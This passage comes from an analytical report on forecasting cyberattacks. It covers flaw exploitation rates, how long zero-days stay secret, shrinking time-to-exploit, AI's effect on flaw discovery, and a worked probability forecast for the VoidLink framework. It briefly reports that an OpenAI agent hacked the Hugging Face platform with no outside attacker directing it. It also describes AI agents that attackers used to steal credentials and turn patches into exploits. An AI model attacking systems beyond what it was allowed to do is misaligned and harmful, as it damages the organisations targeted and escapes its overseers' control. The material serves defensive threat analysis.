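*Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) looked for attempted attacks rather than published code, using records from four networks of sensors and decoys. Between July 2016 and December 2022, the sensors recorded attempts against 12,243 of 192,035 published flaws, or 6.4%.

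The sensors recorded failed attempts as well as successful ones, including attempts against machines that did not have the flaw, so 6.4% is too high an estimate of successful attacks. It may also be too low an estimate of attempts, because most of the sensors detect only attacks that have already been described, and they cover little of the activity inside factories or hospitals. Attackers had also had only weeks to try exploiting flaws published in late 2022.

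In *Expected Exploitability* (2021), Suciu, Nelson and colleagues found evidence of functional exploits for 32,093 of roughly 103,000 flaws, or about 31%. A functional exploit achieves everything the flaw allows, while a proof of concept may only crash the program. Their figure is far higher than Householder's 4.1%, mainly because they also counted exploits listed as functional in commercial databases, even if the code was not public.

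| Study | What it counted | Share of flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Householder and colleagues | Exploit code in two public collections within a year | 4.1% |
| Jacobs and colleagues | Any recorded attempt, 2016 to 2022 | 6.4% |
| Suciu and colleagues | Evidence of a functional exploit within a year | About 31% |

For an analyst with a newly found tool, the more useful rate is how often attackers use a flaw once a working exploit exists. Suciu and colleagues found reports of real attacks on 4,084 flaws. If all of these are among the 32,093 flaws with functional exploits, attackers are known to have used about 13% of that group. By contrast, Jacobs and colleagues found that in December 2022 alone, sensors recorded attempts against 60.5% of the flaws with exploits in Metasploit.

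Much of this gap probably comes from how Metasploit's contributors choose flaws. They prefer flaws worth attacking, and they sometimes add an exploit because attackers are already exploiting the flaw. But the gap also fits the pattern in the leaks, where people were quickest to use the tools that came ready to run.

Publishing exploit code early seems to help attackers more than defenders. Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7*, a study of flaws published from 2017 to 2020, found that when exploit code came out before the patch, attacks began 98 days earlier on average. Companies also took about 10 days longer to fix those flaws, although supporters of early publication argue that it makes people patch sooner. Early publication may not account for all 98 days, since people are more likely to write early exploits for flaws that attackers would have wanted anyway.

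### Predicting which flaws they will exploit

Researchers judge a prediction method by two percentages. *Precision* is the share of flagged flaws that attackers went on to exploit, so low precision means many false alarms. *Recall* is the share of exploited flaws that the method had flagged, so a method with low recall misses many flaws that attackers use.

Jacobs and colleagues tested several methods on the records as they stood on 1 December 2022, then checked the results against the nearly 8,000 flaws that the sensors detected attackers trying to exploit over the next 30 days. The table applies the published percentages to the 192,035 flaws, so most of the counts are approximate.

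| Rule for flagging a flaw | Flagged | Flagged and exploited | Exploited but missed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is on CISA's KEV list | 866 | 460 | 7,300 | 53.2% | 5.9% |
| It has a Metasploit exploit | 1,905 | 1,150 | 6,600 | 60.5% | 14.9% |
| Its EPSS score is at least 0.36 | 6,700 | 5,300 | 2,500 | 78.5% | 67.8% |

In the Metasploit row, precision is 1,150 divided by 1,905, and recall is 1,150 divided by the roughly 7,800 flaws that attackers tried. About 15% of the flaws they tried were in Metasploit, compared with 0.4% of the others, so these data give a likelihood ratio of more than 35. A Metasploit exploit raised the chance of an attempt that month from about 4% to about 60%.

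Severity scores did much worse. Flagging flaws with a CVSS score of 9.7 or higher had a precision of 6.5% and a recall of 32.3%. Cisco Talos (2026) counted about 3,700 flaws from the first half of 2026 with a CVSS score of at least 9, and EPSS gave 95% of them less than a 5% chance of exploitation. The damage a flaw could do is therefore a poor guide to whether anyone will exploit it, and impressive features may likewise be a poor guide to whether malware will be used.

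EPSS was also well calibrated across the scale. For example, attackers tried to exploit about 30% of the flaws to which it gave a 30% chance. But many of its predictions were easier than predicting a first attack, as an analyst must with an unused tool. MITRE published only about 25,000 flaws in 2022, so most of the nearly 8,000 that attackers tried to exploit in December were probably older. Many had been under attack for years, so EPSS only had to predict that the attacks would continue.

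Suciu and colleagues tried to predict an earlier step, whether anyone would develop a functional exploit. They retrained their model every six months, using only data available at the time, and tested it on flaws disclosed between 2010 and 2020. Thirty days after disclosure, the model's precision was 86% at a recall of 60%, compared with 49% for the next best method, which relied largely on Twitter posts.

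The existence of a proof of concept was a weak signal, because many only crash the program and never lead to more. The code itself was much more informative. Features such as its structure and complexity identified half of the exploited flaws with 93% precision. Predictions also improved as people published more about each flaw. On the day of disclosure, the model ranked a typical flaw with no known exploit above 44% of the flaws that had one. Ten days later, that share had fallen to 14%. Both results suggest that an analyst should read a captured tool's code closely and revise the forecast as more details come out.

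The records can also wrongly list a flaw as having no exploit if someone publishes one after the study ends or keeps it secret. When Suciu and colleagues deliberately hid the evidence for some kinds of flaws, it did little harm in most cases, but for two common types of website flaw it lowered the model's precision from 83% to about 60%. They could recover most of the loss by giving the model information about where evidence was likely to be missing.

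Criminals' conversations can also help predict which flaws attackers will exploit. Almukaynizi and colleagues (2017) combined mentions of flaws by security researchers with mentions on dark-web and other hidden sites in *Proactive Identification of Exploits in the Wild Through Vulnerability Mentions Online*. Their model identified 90% of the flaws that attackers exploited and wrongly flagged 13% of the rest, a likelihood ratio of about 7.

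Even a model this good would give mostly false warnings, because exploitation is rare. If attackers exploited 20 of 1,000 flaws, it would give 18 correct warnings and about 127 false ones, for a precision of only 12%. Forum mentions are useful for deciding what to examine first, but most of the flaws they point to will never be attacked.

### How long private exploits stay secret

All these studies track flaws from the time they become public. Private exploits are harder to study, but the research organisation RAND obtained rare access to one collection. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) examined more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016, over half of which were still unknown to the public.

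On average, an exploit and its flaw stayed secret for 6.9 years after someone first found the flaw. A quarter stayed secret for no more than 1.5 years, and another quarter for more than 9.5 years. In a typical year, outsiders discovered and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in the collection. After finding a flaw, researchers took a median of 22 days to build a working exploit.

The Hill's *Government-held security vulnerabilities last for years* reports that the flaws were likely to survive for between 5.39 and 8.84 years. That range can only describe the uncertainty in the average, because half of the flaws survived for less than 1.5 years or more than 9.5 years.

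People in the trade disagreed with RAND. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, Brown, of the exploit seller Exodus, put the average life of an exploit at about one year and the maximum at three. He may have been thinking of popular software such as web browsers, which many people search for flaws and which is updated often, but he was also describing a more recent market than the one covered by much of RAND's data.

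Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* notes that the collection RAND studied was small and possibly unusual. It adds that RAND measured how often a flaw became public, while critics of secrecy worry more about a rival government finding the same flaw and keeping it secret. RAND also did not measure how often the exploits were used. A private exploit can remain secret for seven years because nobody used it, or because its owner used it carefully against a few people.

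Victims can take a long time to notice an attack. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy cite research by Bilge and Dumitraș, who searched the records of 11 million computers and found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before anyone disclosed them. The attacks went on for an average of 312 days before disclosure. Afterward, the number of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000.

The times RAND reported are probably too long for 2026, because AI models now help far more people search for flaws. Nobody seems to have repeated the study with a newer collection, so the size of the change is unknown.

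### The shrinking time to exploit

Mandiant publishes the best-known figures for how quickly attackers exploit a flaw relative to the release of its patch. The average was 63 days for 2018 and 2019, 44 days for 2020 and early 2021, 32 days for 2021 and 2022, and five days for 2023.

The 2023 figure comes from 138 exploited flaws, 97 of which attackers had used as zero-days, according to Bonhomme and Dulaunoy. Mandiant's analysts called their figures conservative, because companies seldom publish the date of the first attack, or give only the month or quarter. The series also covers only exploited flaws. Most flaws are never attacked, so an average of five days doesn't mean that a newly published flaw is likely to be attacked within five days.

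Later figures depend heavily on which list of exploited flaws the analyst uses. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Adversaries Compress Time-to-Exploit Following Vulnerability Disclosure* reports a study by the security company Rapid7 in which the median time from a flaw's publication to its listing in CISA's KEV list fell from 8.5 days to five in 2025. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) used the company's own, much longer list, and its median fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026.

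Bonhomme and Dulaunoy combined several lists. Among flaws with a recorded exploitation date after disclosure, the median delay was 298 days.

The three medians range from five days to nearly ten months mainly because most "exploitation dates" mark some other event. Of the 3,756 dates that Bonhomme and Dulaunoy collected, 2,401 were the day when a list added the flaw. Only 875 came from a decoy or similar system that had detected an attempt itself. More than 1,000 dates fell on days when somebody had added a large batch of old flaws at once. An early version of their data also contained an error that affected 40% of the dates, because one program had recorded the publication of exploit code as exploitation.

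A median from one of these lists can therefore fall because its editors work faster, even if attackers don't. It can also fall because the mix of flaws changes, which seems to have happened at VulnCheck. About 38% of the flaws it added had been attacked within a month of publication, both in 2025 and in the first half of 2026. The median fell largely because flaws published more than a year before their first known exploitation dropped from 36% of additions to 30%.

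### Has AI changed the share, the speed or both?

The most relevant study so far is Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era*, published on 30 September 2026. The group counted the flaws disclosed each month and the flaws that attackers exploited, separating zero-days from *n-days*, which are flaws exploited after disclosure. It also rated the flaws' risk on its own scale and labelled those that AI had probably helped to find.

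Monthly vulnerability disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, according to *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation* (Greig, 2026). Attackers exploited 141 flaws in those eight months, more than the 127 in all of 2025.

| Google's monthly averages | 2025 | January to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited flaws | 10.5 | 18 |
| Zero-days | 8 | 11 |
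| N-days (the difference) | About 2.5 | About 7 |

N-days account for more than half of the increase. *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) reports 22 zero-days in August alone, so the average over the first seven months was only nine or ten a month. Google suggested, as a possible explanation, that attackers may find searching for zero-days harder than having AI tools compare a patch with the old version of a program to work out how to exploit the flaw. The counts can't confirm this because they don't show which tools the attackers used.

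The number of exploited flaws has risen, but more slowly than the number of published flaws. VulnCheck compared the number of flaws added to its list of exploited flaws with the number published in the same six months. The ratio fell from 2.7% in the second half of 2023 to 1.4% in the first half of 2026. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck added 10% more flaws to its list than in the previous six months, while 45% more flaws were published.

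The ratio compares two different groups, because many newly exploited flaws were published years earlier. VulnCheck also tracked flaws by publication date, which is a fairer test. Attackers exploited roughly 200 of the flaws published in the first half of 2026 within 31 days, almost the same as VulnCheck's comparison figures for 2024 (196) and 2025 (194). Far more flaws were published in 2026, so the share exploited that quickly fell. More attacks on the newest flaws may still become public, but late reports affect a 31-day count less than a total.

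VulnCheck's count of exploited flaws held steady while Google's rose 70%, but the two companies count very different things. VulnCheck listed 495 flaws in six months, a third of them in software for managing websites, and Google listed 141 in eight months. VulnCheck's study also ended in June, before the jump in August. Google's increase could therefore be real for the flaws it tracks without extending to small website plugins in general.

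Flaws that AI helped to find are more serious on average. Half of those Google identified let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of other flaws. Google thinks this is largely because researchers direct their AI agents at important software. High-risk flaws of all kinds rose from 131 in January to 350 in August but were still only 3% of disclosures (Woollacott, 2026, *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw being discovered*).

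Attackers do not seem to favour AI-found flaws so far. VulnCheck found that they had exploited 14 of 1,061, or 1.3%, which is close to its rate for all flaws. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.8% to 2.2%. Many of the flaws were also only months old, and public records often omit AI's role in finding a flaw.

Attackers can exploit a known flaw quickly when they want to. An AI agent from the company Hacktron AI found CVE-2026-1731, a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. Greig reports that Google saw one group exploit it within four days of disclosure and five more within a week. The agent belonged to researchers, so AI helped defenders find the flaw, and attackers then exploited it because it had become public.

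AI has clearly increased the number of flaws found. The share that attackers exploit has fallen, probably because discovery has grown faster than attackers' need for new ways in. The evidence on speed is mixed. Google's n-day figures suggest that attackers are turning more published flaws into working attacks, and Rapid7's median time fell. But exploitation was already speeding up before 2023, and VulnCheck found no rise in attacks within the first month. A modest speedup from AI is plausible but not yet established.

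A falling share also does little to help companies defend themselves, because attacks on 18 flaws a month are harder to deal with than attacks on ten, however many other flaws attackers ignore.

### From exploits to an unused framework

An analyst's starting probability for something like VoidLink would depend heavily on which of these rates they used. Over six and a half years, 6.4% of published flaws attracted an exploitation attempt, while 60.5% of those in Metasploit did so in a month. Neither group closely resembles an unused malware framework.

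The 6.4% rate is for flaws, most of which never had a working exploit. A finished framework already has working attack code, so 6.4% is probably too low an estimate of the chance that it will be used. The Metasploit rate is probably too high, because anyone can download Metasploit and a single attempt by any user counts, whereas a private framework may have only one owner. The roughly 13% of functional exploits with known attacks is a closer comparison, but many of those exploits were also public, and the records miss many attacks.

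Exploits are also easier to detect in use than frameworks. Someone who tries an exploit across the internet is likely to hit a decoy, as the first known PHP2Shell attacker did. Attackers usually deploy a framework after breaking into a machine they chose, so it may never reach a decoy. Even if attackers used frameworks and exploits equally often, the public record would show less use of frameworks.

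The biggest difference is that, after discovery, an exploit loses a possible target each time someone installs the patch. Jacobs and colleagues cite research in which a typical company fixed about 15.5% of its open flaws a month. If machines with a particular flaw were patched at that rate, 36% would still be vulnerable after six months and 13% after a year. Companies fix dangerous flaws faster than that, but some never install the patch. EternalBlue still did great damage two months after Microsoft had fixed the flaw it exploited.

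A patch can't make a framework useless in this way, because a framework doesn't depend on a single flaw. Its owner can get in with stolen passwords or any new exploit, then install it. Antivirus companies can learn to recognise the published version, but the owner can alter the code and try again, as the attackers in Poland did within a day. AI makes this easier, and Midnight Blizzard's agents were already rebuilding malware whenever a security product flagged it.

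Exploit studies are a poor guide to when an analyst can stop worrying about an attack framework. If nobody has used an exploit a year after its patch, the danger has usually shrunk along with the number of vulnerable machines. A year without a known victim is much less reassuring about a framework, since its owner may have spent that year improving it. The owner could also have abandoned it in the first week. If nobody else used the framework, it would then go unused, whereas a public exploit remains available to others after one attacker abandons it.

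## Turning a find into a forecast

Without a suitable rate, an analyst has to rely partly on judgement. Google has assessed AI-related threats in a series of reports since November 2025, and other organisations have made forecasts with deadlines. Together these provide a short record of how well experts have anticipated such attacks.

### Five reports from Google

On 5 November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group listed five malware families that used AI in new ways. It had seen three of them in real operations and labelled the other two experimental. Those two were PromptLock, the academic prototype, and PROMPTFLUX, which could not yet break into anything. PROMPTFLUX's developer had also switched off its function for rewriting its own code, but Google still called the technique "an early and significant indicator" of how attackers would use AI.

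On 12 February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described proof-of-concept malware families in general as "early indicators" of future operations. It had not seen any government-backed group make a breakthrough that would fundamentally change the threat. It had seen someone advertise a tool that supposedly created autonomous agents, but had no evidence that attackers were using such capabilities in real attacks.

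By May that had changed. The Google Threat Intelligence Group report that revealed the criminals' zero-day also described the suspected Chinese group that used AI agents against a Japanese technology firm.

The September report, *From Prompting to Autonomy*, went further and described an attack that used AI agents. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), an attacker who was probably after money broke into an organisation's cloud servers and set up a group of AI agents there, using a coding chatbot, a prompt and written instructions. The agents fixed errors and changed internet addresses without an operator, and the attacker had thousands of passwords and other credentials in under six hours. The news site CyberInsider dates the intrusion to the second quarter of 2026.

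Google said in the same report that it had not seen anyone use a fully autonomous attack pipeline against real targets. It had caught a group with suspected links to China using Gemini to design a framework to automate the early stages of an intrusion, but the group never built it. On 30 October, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) gave companies advice on intrusions by people using ARTEX and similar agent-based testing frameworks.

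On 16 November Google reported what it believes is the first attack that AI ran from start to finish. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes the system, which Google named exploit_agent. It compares widely used software before and after each patch, infers which flaw the patch fixed, then drafts an exploit and launches it. The targets were French websites in media, entertainment and education. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) reports that the system was on an exposed server that also held data from victims, which immediately showed that it had been used. Check Point had found VoidLink's source code on an exposed server too, but without victims' data, so it remained unclear for weeks whether VoidLink had been used.

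### Did prototypes come first?

If prototypes are a leading indicator, they should regularly appear before attacks of the same kind. Google's reports allow three comparisons.

| Attack | Nearest earlier prototype or trial | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| APT28 uses malware that queries a model, June 2025 | PROMPTFLUX, found in early June 2025 | Almost none |
| Six-hour credential theft, April to June 2026 | APT31's trial of HexStrike, reported 12 February 2026 | 7 to 20 weeks |
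| exploit_agent, reported 16 November 2026 | The unfinished Chinese framework, reported 8 September 2026 | 10 weeks between reports |

In the first comparison, Google found the prototype and the real attack in the same month, so the prototype gave no useful warning. MalTerminal was probably older than either, but nobody described it publicly until September 2025.

The second interval is long enough for defenders to act on, but there was evidence besides the HexStrike trial. Three months before Google's February report, Anthropic reported GTG-1002, a real espionage campaign in which attackers had Claude do much of the work. That campaign was better evidence than any prototype could be that agents would soon steal credentials on a large scale.

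The third comparison involves two different groups, one with suspected links to China and one Russian-speaking. The real interval is also unknown, because the attacks may have started well before Google reported them. In September Google said only that it had not observed a fully autonomous pipeline, so exploit_agent could already have been running.

Prototypes appeared before the most automated attacks, but so did less automated attacks, which resembled the later attacks more than the prototypes did. "Early indicators" is also too vague a forecast to test because it has no deadline or probability, and almost any later use of AI by an attacker would seem to confirm it.

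Google's statements about what it had not seen were more specific, and they went out of date quickly. The February statement about autonomous agents lasted 88 days, until the May report, and the September statement about fully autonomous pipelines lasted 69 days. These are only two cases, but an analyst who reads "not yet observed" in one of these reports should probably not rely on it for more than a few months.

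In the six-hour theft, the attacker built the tool during the attack, as the French-speaking hacktivist did. If more attackers work this way, there will be fewer finished but unused tools to find, so tools found before any known use will become a worse guide to attacks of this type.

### Forecasts with deadlines

Forecasters often grade a prediction with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

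*Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) on 7 May 2025, contains several forecasts suited to this rule. The NCSC uses fixed terms for probabilities, and *Explaining uncertainty in UK intelligence assessment* gives their ranges. "Unlikely" means about 25–35%, a narrower range than on the American scale, and "highly likely" means about 80–90%.

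| Forecast | Stated probability | Position in early December 2026 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCSC: fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks by 2027 | 25–35% | Arguably happened | 0.42–0.56 if it happened, 0.06–0.12 if not |
| NCSC: AI improves skilled attackers' discovery and use of zero-days | 80–90% | Probably happened | 0.01–0.04 |
| NCSC: AI-enabled tools give more kinds of attacker the ability to break in | 80–90% | Happened | 0.01–0.04 |
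| Google: attackers' use of AI becomes the norm in 2026 | None | Google thinks it happened | None |
| Google adviser: first sustained automated campaigns in 2026 | None | Partly happened | None |

How to judge the first row depends on what counts as "advanced". exploit_agent worked without a human, which NCSC had thought skilled attackers could not yet manage. But it took its ideas from patches, attacked websites rather than well-defended networks, and left an obvious trail. A strict judge could say that nobody has yet automated an advanced attack, and the deadline has not passed. Otto also mentions that an OpenAI agent hacked the AI platform Hugging Face over the summer. No outside attacker ordered it, so whether it counts depends on the definition of an attack.

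The forecast may still have been good even if the event did happen, because events with a 30% probability should happen three times in ten. The NCSC also wrote that technical surprise was likely, which on its scale means a 55–75% probability.

The forecasts in the next two rows also scored well, but they were easier to get right because both trends were already visible in May 2025. The zero-day forecast was also narrower than it appears in the table. The NCSC expected the benefit to go to attackers who could adapt AI models or build their own, but GTG-10007 was using Claude when its agents found possible zero-days in network devices.

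Some forecasts can't be scored even when they include a probability. In January 2024 the NCSC predicted that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of attacks over the next two years. That period is over, but nobody can measure how many attacks there would have been without AI.

Google's forecast has the same weakness. Greenberg (2025) wrote in *Preparing for Threats to Come* that attackers would move from using AI "as an exception to using it as the norm". In September 2026 John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, said "we can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity", according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*. His statement seems to support the forecast, but it is Google's assessment of itself and rests on an assumption rather than a count.

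Individual advisers were more specific. In deSouza (2025), in *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, the Google security adviser Crystal Lister predicted that 2026 would bring the first sustained campaigns in which AI agents find and exploit flaws faster than people can patch them. exploit_agent comes close, though it isn't clear how long the campaign lasted or how often the agents exploited flaws before defenders patched them. Lister made this forecast seven months after the NCSC's and cited the Chinese campaign that Anthropic had reported in the meantime, so the difference between the two forecasts may owe more to that one well-documented attack than to forecasting skill.

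Sri Gourisetti, another of the advisers whom deSouza quoted, expected a flood of AI-generated malicious code that didn't work. After the PHP2Shell patches in October, hundreds of purported exploits appeared within days, and Otto reports that most were non-functional and probably AI-generated. Gourisetti was writing about malware in factories, so he was only partly right, but his prediction was less obvious than most. A third adviser's forecast, that "we may witness the first major AI-driven cybersecurity breach", cannot be wrong because it includes the word "may".

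### Predicting attacks from outside signals

Years before these forecasts, IARPA, which funds research for US intelligence agencies, ran a programme that tried to produce warnings automatically. IARPA described the aim as forecasting attacks "hours to weeks earlier than existing methods". Its *Cyber-attack Automated Unconventional Sensor Environment (CAUSE)* explains that defenders usually notice an attack in its later phases, but that attackers' planning and reconnaissance might leave traces elsewhere first.

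*Discovering Signals from Web Sources to Predict Cyber Attacks* (Goyal, Hossain and colleagues, 2018), from one CAUSE project, tested whether counts of security terms online improved forecasts that relied only on past attacks. The researchers counted how often 50 terms appeared each day on nearly 300 dark-web and similar sites, on Twitter and on about 70 blogs. For the attacks, they used two organisations' records of malware found by antivirus software, malicious e-mails received and employee visits to malicious sites.

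The best signals improved the forecasts' F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Blogs tracked attacks most closely at one organisation and dark-web sites did at the other, so an analyst could not assume that a signal that worked for one company would work for the next. Twitter tracked them least closely at both.

Goyal and colleagues also tested so many combinations that some will match past attacks by chance. They used 50 terms in three sources, which makes 150 signals, and compared each with attacks up to 30 days later. That gives 4,650 combinations for each type of attack. A signal chosen this way is convincing only if it keeps working on new data, and the improvement the researchers emphasise is for the top signals, not the typical one.

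*DARKMENTION* (Almukaynizi, Marin and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that learned simple rules from the same programme's data. One rule might be that if people on certain forums mention a particular piece of software, a company has a 40–50% chance of receiving a malicious e-mail exactly three days later. The system's F1 scores were about 45% higher than a baseline at one company and 57% higher at the other, and its warnings came an average of three days before attacks.

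These are relative gains, so a 45% improvement might mean a rise from 0.20 to 0.29, which would still leave many false alarms and missed attacks. The researchers ran these evaluations themselves, on three months of data from a defence company and four weeks from a financial firm. A NATO research group's workshop report, *Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense* (2018), described one of the statistical methods as effective "in some limited cases".

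CAUSE showed that outside signals can help predict routine attacks, which is a different task from predicting the first use of a new tool. Large companies receive malicious e-mails constantly, so a model has hundreds of past events to learn from, whereas VoidLink had no public history in January 2026.

*A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense* (2026) covers public warning signals before rarer and more serious attacks, such as the one on the American fuel company Colonial Pipeline in 2021. OSINT, or open-source intelligence, is information that anyone can obtain. Of 117 signals dated on or before the day of an attack, half appeared at least 23 days ahead, and the middle half appeared between 6 and 59 days ahead. Twenty appeared on the day itself, too late to help most defenders.

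Three weeks is enough time to search a network or install patches. But these lead times describe only signals that preceded a known attack, so they don't show how likely an attack is after a signal.

### Laboratory demonstrations as a rival indicator

Unlike attackers, researchers usually announce what their AI systems can do. Google's Big Sleep agent found a zero-day in late 2024, about 18 months before Google reported the criminals' exploit. Hultquist told CyberScoop that this was the "watershed moment" because it proved AI could find such flaws, and that Google had been expecting criminals to follow.

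That is a much longer warning than any prototype in Google's reports gave, but the real interval could be shorter or longer than 18 months. Hultquist thinks other AI-developed zero-days were probably already in use by May 2026, which may make it shorter. Google had not determined whether AI discovered the criminals' flaw. If a person did, this case doesn't show criminals repeating what Big Sleep had done, and the interval would be longer.

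Demonstrations do not always come first either. New York University's PromptLock appeared in August 2025, two months after APT28 had attacked real targets with malware that queried a language model. When demonstrations do come first, they may give only a few days' warning. Riley reports that attackers exploited two flaws in PaperCut's print-management software as zero-days in late August 2026. Researchers used language models to write working exploits within a day of the flaws' disclosure. Four days after disclosure, GreyNoise was tracking a campaign that had hit hundreds of organisations, probably with exploits written using models.

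A demonstration can also give clear evidence of progress in one skill but not in another. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations access to its Mythos model, citing a leap in hacking ability. Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

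We would expect more attacks on flaws that are already public if models improve mainly at exploiting flaws, and more zero-days if they improve at finding them. Google's figures for 2026 show both rising. But Mythos may not have caused this, since few people had access to it, and Google is confident that the criminals with the zero-day used neither Mythos nor Gemini.

The two indicators help with different forecasts. Big Sleep gave a year and a half's warning that AI could find zero-days, but it didn't show who would use one. The criminals' script revealed a particular group's plan, so Google could warn the software's maker. The details of a find are a better guide to whether anyone will use that tool than what the best laboratories can do.

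### Working through a VoidLink forecast

Suppose that on 15 January 2026, two days after Check Point's first report, an analyst wanted to forecast whether VoidLink would turn out to have victims. The analyst could ask a question that can be settled later, such as "By 30 June 2026, will a security company other than Check Point publicly report at least one victim of VoidLink?" Victims of any version of VoidLink count. A confirmed authorised test does not count, but a company's report of victims does, even if the company cannot rule out a test.

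The first step is to choose a reference class, a group of past cases similar enough to supply a starting probability.

| Possible reference class | Rate | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related files in Unit 42's study | 3% on customers' computers | Mostly research code; Unit 42 published it in August 2026 |
| Flaws with functional exploits | About 13% with known attacks | Exploits are not frameworks, and many were public |
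| PIPEDREAM, XZ Utils, COSMICENERGY, Bootkitty and FrostyGoop | 1 in 5 probably used | Only five cases, all well known |

The third group is the closest match, because each case was an unusual tool that researchers examined before they knew of any victim. One in five is a very weak basis for a rate, but 20%, or odds of 0.25, is a reasonable place to start.

The next step is to adjust for what Check Point had found, using likelihood ratios. These are the analyst's own estimates:

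- **Working servers.** VoidLink's command server and the operator's web page already worked. Tools on their way to real use probably have these about twice as often as abandoned projects do, so the ratio is 2.
- **Rapid builds.** The developers were improving the samples quickly, which suggests a project with a purpose. But this overlaps with the first point, since people who maintain working servers are usually still developing. A ratio of 1.2 avoids counting the same evidence twice.
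- **Operator skill.** Skilled people are more likely to carry out an attack and less likely to get caught. The question requires a published report, so the second effect probably outweighs the first. The ratio is 0.75.

The odds become 0.25 × 2 × 1.2 × 0.75 = 0.45, or a probability of 31%. The analyst should round this to 30% because the estimates are rough.

To reach 70%, the analyst would need a combined ratio of about 9 instead of 1.8. That is close to the ratio of 10 in the earlier invented example of a staged tool beside a list of targets, but Check Point had reported no such list. An analyst who treated VoidLink as just another AI-related file would have estimated about 3%.

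The forecast should also drop as time passes without a report. On 15 April, 76 of the 166 days remained. If no report had appeared by then and the chance of one was the same every day, the forecast should have dropped from 30% to about 15%.

In the event, Cisco Talos reported victims on 10 February, 26 days after the forecast.

| Forecast | Score, since a report appeared | Score if none had appeared | Average score if 30% of such questions come true |
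|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.37 |

One result cannot show which of these analysts is better at forecasting, even though the boldest forecast scored best on it. If 30% of comparable tools turn out to have victims within the forecast period, the analyst who says 30% every time will have the lowest (best) average score, and the one who says 70% every time will have the highest (worst).

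The exact wording of the question matters as much as the arithmetic. If, after Check Point revealed the AI-written plans on 20 January, the analyst had asked only about victims of the AI-built version, the 3% forecast would have scored best and the 70% forecast worst, because no such victim had been publicly confirmed by the deadline. People could cite either result to claim that VoidLink proved them right.

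Hindsight makes the calculation look more orderly than it would have been in January. Anyone who does it now knows the answer and can adjust the ratios to fit, as Grabo noted about the Cuban missile study. Both 0.75 and 1.5 are defensible ratios for skill, and changing from the first to the second, on the view that capable people are much more likely to attack, would raise the forecast to 47%.

The attacks on the Talos victims also dated back to September 2025, before Check Point found anything. A forecaster who said 70% would have been right about what researchers would learn, rather than about future attacks. The question would have to count only victims attacked after the find to test whether a find predicts future attacks.

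### What to record about each find

Better starting probabilities would require researchers to keep consistent records of every find, including those that lead nowhere. VoidLink's entry could look like this.

| Detail to record | VoidLink's entry | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Dates of the earliest trace, the find and its publication | September 2025 (added later); December 2025; 13 January 2026 | Measuring lead times |
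| How the tool came to light | A copy on VirusTotal, then an exposed server | Estimating how much careless developers skew the record |
| Version and file fingerprints | Version 2.0 in the plans; fingerprints published | Matching the tool to later victims |
| Stage of development and signs of intent | Unfinished samples; working server; no target list reported | Comparing like with like |
| AI's role and the evidence for it | Nearly all of the code, from planning files | Separating AI-built tools from others |
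| Whose telemetry researchers searched, and for which dates | Check Point's; dates unpublished | Judging how much "no victims seen" is worth |
| What defenders did after the find | Published fingerprints and analysis | Checking whether disclosure prevented use |
| Who else has the code | At least Elastic and UAT-9921 | Distinguishing private finds from leaks |
| First known use, and when it became public | September 2025; 10 February 2026 | Separating new attacks from late discoveries |
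| Status after 6, 12 and 24 months | Victims known; none confirmed for version 2.0 | Handling tools that are still unused |

Companies already know most of these details when they publish. The status checks are the most likely to be missing, because a company has little reason to announce that nothing has happened with a tool for two years. Without them, nobody can tell whether a tool is still unused or researchers have stopped watching it.

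The entry should also include a forecast made on the day of the find, with a probability, a deadline and a rule for deciding whether it came true. Researchers could then check their judgement as well as the tools.

The records would take a while to become useful. If attackers used 10 of the first 50 tools within a year, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 11% to 33%. With 40 of the first 200, it would narrow to about 15% to 26%. Researchers could reach 200 tools much sooner by pooling their records, as long as they agreed on what counts as one tool and counted each sample only once.
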